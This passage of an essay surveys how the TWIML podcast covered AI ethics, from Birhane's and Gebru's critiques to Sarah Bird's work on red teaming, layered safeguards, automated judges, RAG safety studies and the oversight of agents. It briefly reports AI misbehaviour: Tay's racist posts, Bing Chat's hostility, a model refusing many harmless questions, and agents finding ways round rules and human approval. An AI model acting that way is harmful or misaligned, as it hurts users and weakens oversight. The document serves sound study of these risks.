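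Birhane next challenged an assumption that much of machine learning depends on, that data points are independent and identically distributed. This means that knowing one example doesn't help you predict the next, and that all the examples come from one unchanging source. If the assumption holds, a model that works on last year's data will work on this year's. Birhane said people aren't like that. Someone may talk one way at work and another at a party, and a model that treats both as samples of one fixed personality will be wrong about them. Machine learning, she said, "cannot stabilize this continually moving nature of being".

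Engineers can address part of this by monitoring a model, retraining it on recent data, or using domain adaptation, as Gebru did with cars. But classifying cars doesn't change them, whereas in Wallach's policing example the forecast itself leads to new arrests, and retraining the model on those arrests makes the problem worse.

Birhane's alternative is relational ethics. She and Cummins argue that any solution should start from the people a system affects most, even if another solution would benefit the majority. Understanding should come before prediction, so researchers who find a pattern in prison data should ask what history produced it before using it to forecast crime. Developers should recognise that their systems help to set social norms. Everyone should expect the meanings of "bias" and "fairness" to change, and keep every solution open to revision. Birhane and Cummins accept that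 technical fixes are necessary, but object that such fixes can hide a bias and leave people thinking it has been solved.

Birhane (2021) developed the idea in a longer article, *Algorithmic injustice*. A Stanford journal later published a hostile reply, *Against Relationality*, in which St. Johns (2023) argued that Birhane had taken much of her method from the Western tradition she was criticising. The idea of "lived experience", for example, goes back to the German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey. St. Johns added that Birhane idealises African communal ethics, parts of which endorse patriarchy and natural hierarchy. These points weaken Birhane's contrast between West and non-West, but they do little to show that a bank or police force should ignore the people its system hurts most.

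The objection about statistics is more practical. St. Johns pointed out that nobody could defend the claim that Black women have the highest rate of pregnancy complications without classifying and counting people. That's true, and it would be a strong reply to anyone who wanted to stop collecting data. It is a weaker argument against putting understanding before prediction, because a health survey can reveal a disparity and help people understand it without labeling any particular woman a bad risk.

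St. Johns argued more convincingly that experience can't settle what is right. The writer Ernst Jünger drew on his experience of the First World War when he attacked democracy. Experiences also conflict. Suppose some residents of a poor neighbourhood want fewer police because officers harass their sons, and others want more because they are afraid of burglars. Both groups are vulnerable, and relational ethics requires a team to listen to them but doesn't specify what it should do next.

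TWIML concedes that accounting for all this in practice is "still a very tricky problem". Birhane's advice was to accept that contexts change and to "embrace reiteration and revision". A team could act on some of that by setting a date to reconsider what its model predicts, or by giving affected people a say before work starts. It would still need another principle for deciding when to stop revising and release the product.

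### The case against ever larger language models

In March 2021, in episode 467, Charrington interviewed Bender and Mitchell about "Stochastic Parrots", a paper they had written with Gebru and Angelina McMillan-Major. The paper is about language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text. Google had by then parted with both Gebru and Mitchell, but TWIML says the episode's main priority was the paper's message.

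In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) begin with how fast language models have grown. A well-known model from 2019 had 340 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and one from early 2021 had 1.57 trillion. They ask what burdens this growth creates and who bears them. They cite an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. Google engineers later estimated that the search emitted a few tonnes. Bender, Gebru and colleagues say that people in the Maldives bear the risk of rising seas, while companies build the models mainly for English speakers.

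"Stochastic Parrots" makes a stronger argument about data. Even a very large sample of the internet doesn't represent everyone, because every step in collecting it favours people whom the web already serves well. The developers of GPT-2, an earlier model, collected pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67 per cent of Reddit's American users were men. The makers of another dataset threw out every page containing any of about 400 banned words, most of them sexual. That removes pornography, but also pages that LGBTQ people have written for one another. Because retraining is expensive, a model may also go on repeating attitudes that society has since abandoned, which the paper calls "value-lock". Birhane had made much the same point about models that assume a stable world.

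"Stochastic Parrots" recommends setting aside money for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as the team can document. This would apply the idea of datasheets to language models. But nobody can document most of the web in any detail, so the rule would have stopped the development of nearly all large language models.

"Stochastic Parrots" argues that when people talk, each builds up a picture of what the other knows and intends, while a language model learns only which words tend to follow which. But the paper says readers are so used to finding an intention behind fluent text that they supply one anyway. It therefore calls the model a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". The phrase doesn't mean that models only copy; one co-author, quoted in *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, has explained that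 they aren't designed to play text back word for word.

The danger is that people will trust text that nobody is responsible for. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them" in Hebrew. The Hebrew was fluent, so readers had no sign of a mistake in the text.

"Stochastic Parrots" considers the objection that smaller models would deprive people of real benefits, such as automatic captions for deaf viewers. Its answer is that the largest models were generally too slow for live captions, and that researchers could look for other ways to improve captioning. The paper also recommends the pre-mortem, which TWIML lists among the topics of the interview. Before building anything, a team imagines that the project has failed and works backwards to possible causes. The paper suggests panels of people with first-hand experience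 as well, which would be one way to put Birhane's starting point into practice.

Later models have confirmed the warnings about bias, undocumented data and fluent but false text. They have also solved new mathematical problems and written complex working software, which is hard to reconcile with what the paper suggests, that such models cheat their way through tests of understanding. Bender has kept the parrot metaphor, and in *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* she also suggests "synthetic text extruding machine". The paper's arguments about data and cost don't depend on whether the models understand meaning.

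### How Gebru left Google

Gebru told MIT Technology Review in December 2020 that, shortly before Thanksgiving, a Google vice-president, Megan Kacholia, had ordered her to retract the paper. She spent the holiday writing a six-page answer to the criticisms and asked for a conversation. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or taken the authors' names off it. A few days later, Gebru learned from members of her team that she no longer had a job.

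Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, gave a different account in an email to staff. He said the authors had submitted the paper for internal review a day before the deadline, though reviewers needed two weeks, and had ignored research on making models more efficient and less biased. He said Gebru had then set conditions for staying, including being told the names of everyone managers had consulted, and had written that she would otherwise agree on a leaving date. He said Google had accepted her resignation.

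Gebru agreed that she had set conditions, but said she had meant to discuss them after her holiday and that Google had fired her by ending her employment at once. Neither side disputes that she offered to leave under certain circumstances or that Google chose the date she left. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition calling her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship".

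Dean's criticism of the research is hard to check, because Gebru had planned to revise the draft. The published version does discuss smaller models, energy use and tests for bias. Mitchell signed it as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", and Bender (2022), in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, credits three more contributors not named on the paper.

### Whether ethics teams inside companies can work

Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021 with money from charitable foundations. In episode 568, in April 2022, she talked about how to build such an institution and choose its research. TWIML's *Daring to DAIR* (2022) says the conversation also covered whether to be pessimistic about ethics teams inside companies, given those companies' power.

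The notes leave out her answer, but she had given one to MIT Technology Review soon after leaving Google. She wanted more of this research to take place outside companies, though she didn't want companies to stop doing it, and she wanted legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers inside them. Without that protection, she said, researchers risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work, which covers up a problem and changes nothing.

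By 2025 Gebru, still head of DAIR, had grown more radical. In a 2017 talk she had compared AI safeguards to seat belts, which car companies resisted for years. In *Through to Thriving*, she told Navaroli (2025) that she would now ask how cars came to dominate transport and whose idea that was.

The fate of other guests' teams gives pessimists some support. Google fired Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files out of the company. It kept a responsible AI group, under a new head. Rumman Chowdhury, a guest in 2020, left Accenture that year, founded a start-up called Parity AI, and joined Twitter in February 2021 to lead its machine-learning ethics team. Later that year Twitter published evidence that its automatic photo-cropping slightly favoured white faces, and largely stopped using it, so a team like hers could change a product. Elon Musk laid off Chowdhury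 and nearly all of her team in November 2022, a week after he bought Twitter. Microsoft's ethics and society team, which Lane had led, had about 30 people at its largest. The company moved most of them elsewhere in 2022 and laid off the rest in March 2023.

Some of these cuts had little to do with ethics. Musk laid off about half of Twitter's staff, and Microsoft was cutting 10,000 jobs. But they show that even good ethics work can easily end when a company changes owners or has a bad year.

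Microsoft also kept its central Office of Responsible AI, and Sarah Bird's role at the company grew from program manager, when she first came on the show in 2019, to chief product officer for responsible AI by her return in 2024. Her job is to make products safe enough to release, which Microsoft has an obvious reason to pay for. It is harder to see why a company would keep paying people to ask, as Gebru and Mitchell did, whether it should be building the product.

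## Sarah Bird in 2019 and 2024, and the turn to generative AI

Bird's work at Microsoft was to turn research into products, and she talked about tools in both of her interviews on the show. Charrington recorded the first, episode 322, at Microsoft's Ignite conference in Orlando and released it on 4 December 2019. Bird was then working on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for building and running models. Microsoft sponsored both this episode and the 2024 one.

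Charrington mentioned a tweet in which Rachel Thomas complained that people talk about AI ethics as if it were a solved problem, and asked Bird whether it was. "No, absolutely not," Bird replied, according to the TWIML AI Podcast's *Responsible AI in Practice with Sarah Bird (Transcript)*. She expected the problem never to go away, but thought practitioners could already be doing many things that they weren't.

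### Explaining a prediction

Her first example was InterpretML, a free toolkit for finding out why a model gave the answer it did. One way to use it is to build a "glass-box" model, which is simple enough for people to read. For example, a short decision tree might reject loan applicants who have missed two payments and owe more than half a year's income, and a loan officer can read that rule and object to it. For "black-box" models such as large neural networks, which nobody can read that way, the toolkit has methods that change the inputs and observe how the output changes.

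SHAP, one of the methods Bird named, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. Suppose a model scores loan applicants out of 100, the average score is 50, and Ana gets 44. If the model used her actual income and typical values for everything else, it would score her 70. If it used only her actual debts, it would score her 40. Her income adds 20 points if it is added first, but only 4 if it is added after her debts (from 40 to 44). SHAP averages the two to get 12. The same calculation for her debts gives −18, and the two contributions add up to −6, the difference between Ana's score and the average.

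An explanation like this can show that a model relies heavily on postcode, which may be a proxy for race, but not that Ana's score is right or that debts should count so much.

Charrington had interviewed Cynthia Rudin of Duke University, who argues that nobody should use black-box models where someone's life or liberty is at stake. He asked Bird whether tools for explaining such models encourage people to use them where they shouldn't. Bird said the industry hadn't decided. She said explanations and rigorous testing were both ways to check that a model was doing the right thing, but didn't say how much testing would be enough for decisions such as bail. She added that engineers had built safety-critical systems on technologies they didn't understand in every detail.

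He also worried that tools let people think less about what they are doing. Bird agreed, and said her team tried to design tools that encourage exploration rather than just show a green light. Fairlearn, which Microsoft announced that week, followed the same approach. It can retrain a model repeatedly to shrink a gap between groups, but the user has to choose the groups and one of several parity metrics. Fairlearn handled one choice at a time, so a model it had balanced between men and women might still treat age groups very differently. One paper had catalogued 21 metrics, but Bird advised teams to first ask lawyers and other experts what fairness means in their setting, such as hiring, and then look for a metric that fits.

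### Hiding one person in the data

Bird was also working with Harvard on free software for differential privacy. Suppose a clinic reports that 20 of its patients have a certain disease. Anyone who knows the status of every patient but one can work out the last. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random number to the total before anyone sees it. The amount of noise has to be large enough that, for any published result,

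P(result with your record) ≤ e^ε × P(result without your record)

where ε (epsilon) is a number that the holder of the data chooses. The same limit applies with the two sides swapped. At ε = 0.1, no result is more than about 10.5 per cent likelier with your record than without it, so the result reveals very little about you. For a simple count, the usual method then adds or subtracts about 10 on average. That hardly matters if the true figure is 20,000, but it makes a figure of 20 useless. The cost therefore falls mainly on statistics about small groups, which someone looking for discrimination may badly need.

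Charrington raised a related worry, that the technique would make the 2020 US census, the first to use it, harder for researchers to study. Bird answered that the results would often be accurate enough and that privacy was sometimes worth the trade-off. She recalled a study that had recreated about 40 per cent of Americans' data from the published reports of the 1940 census. The Census Bureau in fact ran that experiment on the 2010 census. It recreated 46 per cent of the records exactly but could correctly name only about 17 per cent of the population.

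Her software added noise to answers from a central database, whose operator could see the real data. Apple adds noise to the data on each iPhone before collecting it, so users don't have to trust the operator, but Apple needs data from many more people to get an accurate answer.

### Testing what a system says

Bird returned in episode 691, on 1 July 2024, to discuss generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. By then she had led the responsible AI work on GitHub Copilot, which helps programmers write code, and on Microsoft's new Bing, according to TWIML's *Sarah Bird*.

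The tools of 2019 don't fit such systems well. A loan model produces one number, which can often be checked against past records. A chatbot can produce almost any text, most questions have no single right answer, and users seldom state their race or gender. SHAP could estimate how much each word of a question affected a reply, but a team couldn't use that to predict the chatbot's reply to the next person. So the work moved from examining a model's predictions to testing what a whole system says or does, much as Bird had suggested it could in her answer about Rudin.

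The TWIML AI Podcast's *How Microsoft Scales Testing and Safety for Generative AI with Sarah Bird* (2024) lists two Microsoft failures among its topics. Microsoft put the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Within a day it was posting racist messages, partly because users set out to provoke it, and Microsoft withdrew it. Bing Chat, released in 2023, declared its love for a journalist and was hostile to other users, often in long conversations, and Microsoft soon limited their length. Both chatbots had needed defences that could adapt quickly to unforeseen behaviour. The episode notes mention such defences but don't spell out the lessons Bird drew.

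One way to foresee more of it is red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system behave badly to find faults before users do. Bird described Microsoft's practice in a later interview, Pioneers of AI's *How Microsoft is democratizing safe AI*. When the company gets a new AI technology, the red team gets access first, so that other teams can build tests and safeguards alongside the product. Red-teamers look for stereotyping, leaks of private data and dangerous information about weapons. Software then turns one person's idea for an attack into many variants. Bird said she was very bad at red teaming herself because the system only ever gave her pleasant, harmless responses.

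Layered defence means using several safeguards instead of relying on one. The developer trains the model to refuse some requests, the platform filters inputs and outputs, staff watch for abuse, and the user checks the answer. If three layers each miss one bad output in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a thousand gets through. In practice the mistakes are often related, because an oddly worded request that gets past the model's training may get past the filter too.

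No team can read every test result, so companies use other models as judges. The 2024 notes stress that automated testing has to work alongside human judgment, and there is now good evidence for that. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) compared three widely used automated judges on the same answers to harmful questions. Overall, the judges flagged between 14 and 20 per cent of the answers as unsafe. On questions about fraud, however, two flagged about 15 per cent and the third flagged 0.2 per cent, probably because fraud wasn't among the four kinds of content it was set to detect. A company using only that judge would have concluded that its system almost never helped fraudsters.

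### What became of fairness

Two interviews between Bird's appearances show the change under way. In May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Margaret Mitchell returned to the podcast as chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets. *Data Rights, Quantification and Governance for Ethical AI with Margaret Mitchell* describes her interest in sharing datasets inclusively and in models that don't work disproportionately badly for some groups. She was also using model cards and similar cards for data to make careful development easier for more people.

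Michael Kearns, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania who also worked with Amazon, followed in December 2023. *Responsible AI in the Generative Era with Michael Kearns* lists privacy, false statements by models and ways of testing them among its topics. Kearns also discussed Amazon's service cards, which apply the idea of model cards to a company's own products and so help fill the gap Charrington had raised with Mira Lane. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sponsored the episode. In a talk he gave with a colleague that year, summarised by AWS, Kearns said responsible AI was harder to define for generative models and recommended defining narrow uses. It is much easier to define unfairness for software that ranks job applicants than for a chatbot with many uses.

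Bird still puts fairness first when she explains responsible AI. She told Pioneers of AI that Microsoft looks for much the same harms Wallach listed in 2019. Bird added that this "says nothing about the bigger picture", such as whether using AI reinforces existing power structures, a question Wallach had wanted teams to consider from the start. Testing thousands of features is much easier with Bird's narrower definition, but a system could pass every test and still do the damage that worried Wallach and Birhane.

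Her team's work has sometimes gone beyond that definition. The host, Rana el Kaliouby, asked whether Microsoft had ever withdrawn a product for failing its standards. Bird said the company had stopped its facial recognition software from guessing people's gender and emotions. Someone's appearance doesn't reveal their identity, and a smile doesn't prove that they're happy. Like Birhane's objections, this one was to the task itself.

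In Syntax's *Is Responsible AI Possible?* (2025), Bird recalled a similar question from early in her career, when customers asked whether they could use her research to interview job applicants automatically. She thought, "maybe you could, but should you?" She now sorts the risks of AI into malfunction, misuse and wider effects on society, such as disrupted jobs. Unfair treatment could come under any of the three, but it is no longer the main focus.

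### Why retrieved documents don't make a model safer

Episode 732, in May 2025, was about a danger that arises only when a model becomes part of a larger system. Many companies use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the model the most relevant ones along with the user's question. Sebastian Gehrmann, head of responsible AI at the financial data company Bloomberg, explained why RAG may not make a model safer, even though it reduces false answers (TWIML AI Podcast, *RAG Risks*, 2025).

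In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, his colleagues An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 language models, first on their own and then with five paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia. An automated judge rated the answers. Eight of the models became markedly less safe with the paragraphs. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers to 0.3 per cent of the questions without them and 9.2 per cent with them.

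Harmful documents explain only part of this. About 95 per cent of the retrieved sets contained nothing harmful, but Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9 per cent of the time with these sets, compared with 31.5 per cent with harmful ones. Sometimes a model used harmless facts harmfully, such as by turning an article on how to answer a false claim into a speech promoting it. At other times it added information from its training, despite instructions to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training, which mostly uses questions without documents, doesn't carry over well to summarising sources.

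Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, stayed very safe throughout. Gemma-7B, from Google, also looked safe, but this was because it often failed to find answers in the documents, and it refused 22 per cent of harmless questions.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested the explanation on five newer small models by controlling which documents each one received. All five gave unsafe answers most often when a document contained the harmful information. When the documents covered the same topic but didn't contain the answer, three models gave unsafe answers at roughly their usual rate or below, one was slightly above it, and only Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly worse. Irrelevant documents led to the safest answers, so a longer prompt alone doesn't cause the problem. Safe documents can make a model less safe, but this depends heavily on the model, so a company has to test the combination of model and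 documents it plans to use.

Neither study measures whether a system serves some users worse than others. The 20 kinds of harm in the 2026 test include hate speech and hate crimes, but not unequal treatment by the system itself. Gehrmann also discussed a list of risks specific to finance, because general safety lists miss much of what can go wrong there.

### Agents and human approval

By 2026 many of the show's guests were building agents, systems that carry out tasks by using other software. In episode 770, in June, Devvret Rishi of the data security company Rubrik discussed why fixed rules and human approval don't control agents well. An agent may find a way round a rule. If it takes thousands of actions, the person approving them will soon stop reading. The TWIML AI Podcast's *Why AI Agents Break the GenAI Security Model with Devvret Rishi* (2026) says review can then become "security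 theater". Rishi preferred software that monitors agents as they work, blocks forbidden actions and reverses damage. Rubrik sells such software, so he had a commercial interest in recommending it.

Bird's view is similar, although Microsoft sells agents. She told Pioneers of AI that checking every output "would defeat the point", and she wants agents to ask for approval only when the stakes are high. People would do more of the checking beforehand, by deciding which tests an agent must pass. Howard's robot experiment is another reason not to depend on a person checking at the end of the process.

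### Counting series and titles

The names of the show's series reflect part of this change. From 2018 to 2020, TWIML ran five series named for trust, society or Black researchers: Black in AI in each of the three years, Trust in AI at the end of 2018, and AI for the Benefit of Society in 2019. In the trust series, Parinaz Sobhani discussed transparency, fairness and accountability (TWIML AI Podcast's *Trust and AI with Parinaz Sobahni* (2018)), and Kathryn Hume closed the series with a framework for companies that sell to consumers (TWIML AI Podcast's *Operationalizing Ethical AI with Kathryn Hume* (2018)). The show's lists include 33 later series, mostly about conferences, companies' events and yearly trends, and none is named for trust, society or Black researchers.

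None of the titles of the 20 episodes from 727 to 746, in the TWIML AI Podcast's 2025 list, mentions bias, fairness, ethics, responsible AI or an obvious synonym. Nor do any of the latest 20, from 767 in May 2026 to 786 on 24 November. If titles about the safety and security of AI systems also count, each group has one, Gehrmann's and Rishi's. In the first half of 2020, Charrington interviewed Gebru, Birhane, Goel and Chowdhury within 46 episodes. The comparison is rough because the 2020 count goes by subject rather than title, and the 46-episode run begins and ends with a relevant episode.

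The rule's main weakness is that titles miss topics discussed in the episodes. Episode 780 is about ranking products for online shoppers, but its summary includes the boundary between personalisation and surveillance. Episode 783, on AI that does research, covers whether commercial incentives can keep increasingly capable systems aligned. Many recent titles, such as "Is RAG Dead?", are also written to catch the eye and are less informative about the contents. Series names can't be relied on either. Mitchell's 2022 interview belonged to a series about a machine learning conference, and *Towards a Systems-Level Approach to Fair ML with Sarah M. Brown* was a separate episode on fairness after the last themed series.

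Generative AI is the obvious explanation for the recent titles, since it changed what the field was building and what could go wrong. It can't explain why the themed series stopped, because the last one ran in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. The pandemic may have contributed, since Charrington had found the first Black in AI guests by going to a workshop in person. But TWIML kept making conference series until 2023, so it could have made another about fairness. The later end of those conference series may explain why fewer academics came on to discuss new papers on the subject. The cuts to corporate ethics teams also left fewer people in industry whose job was to talk about it.
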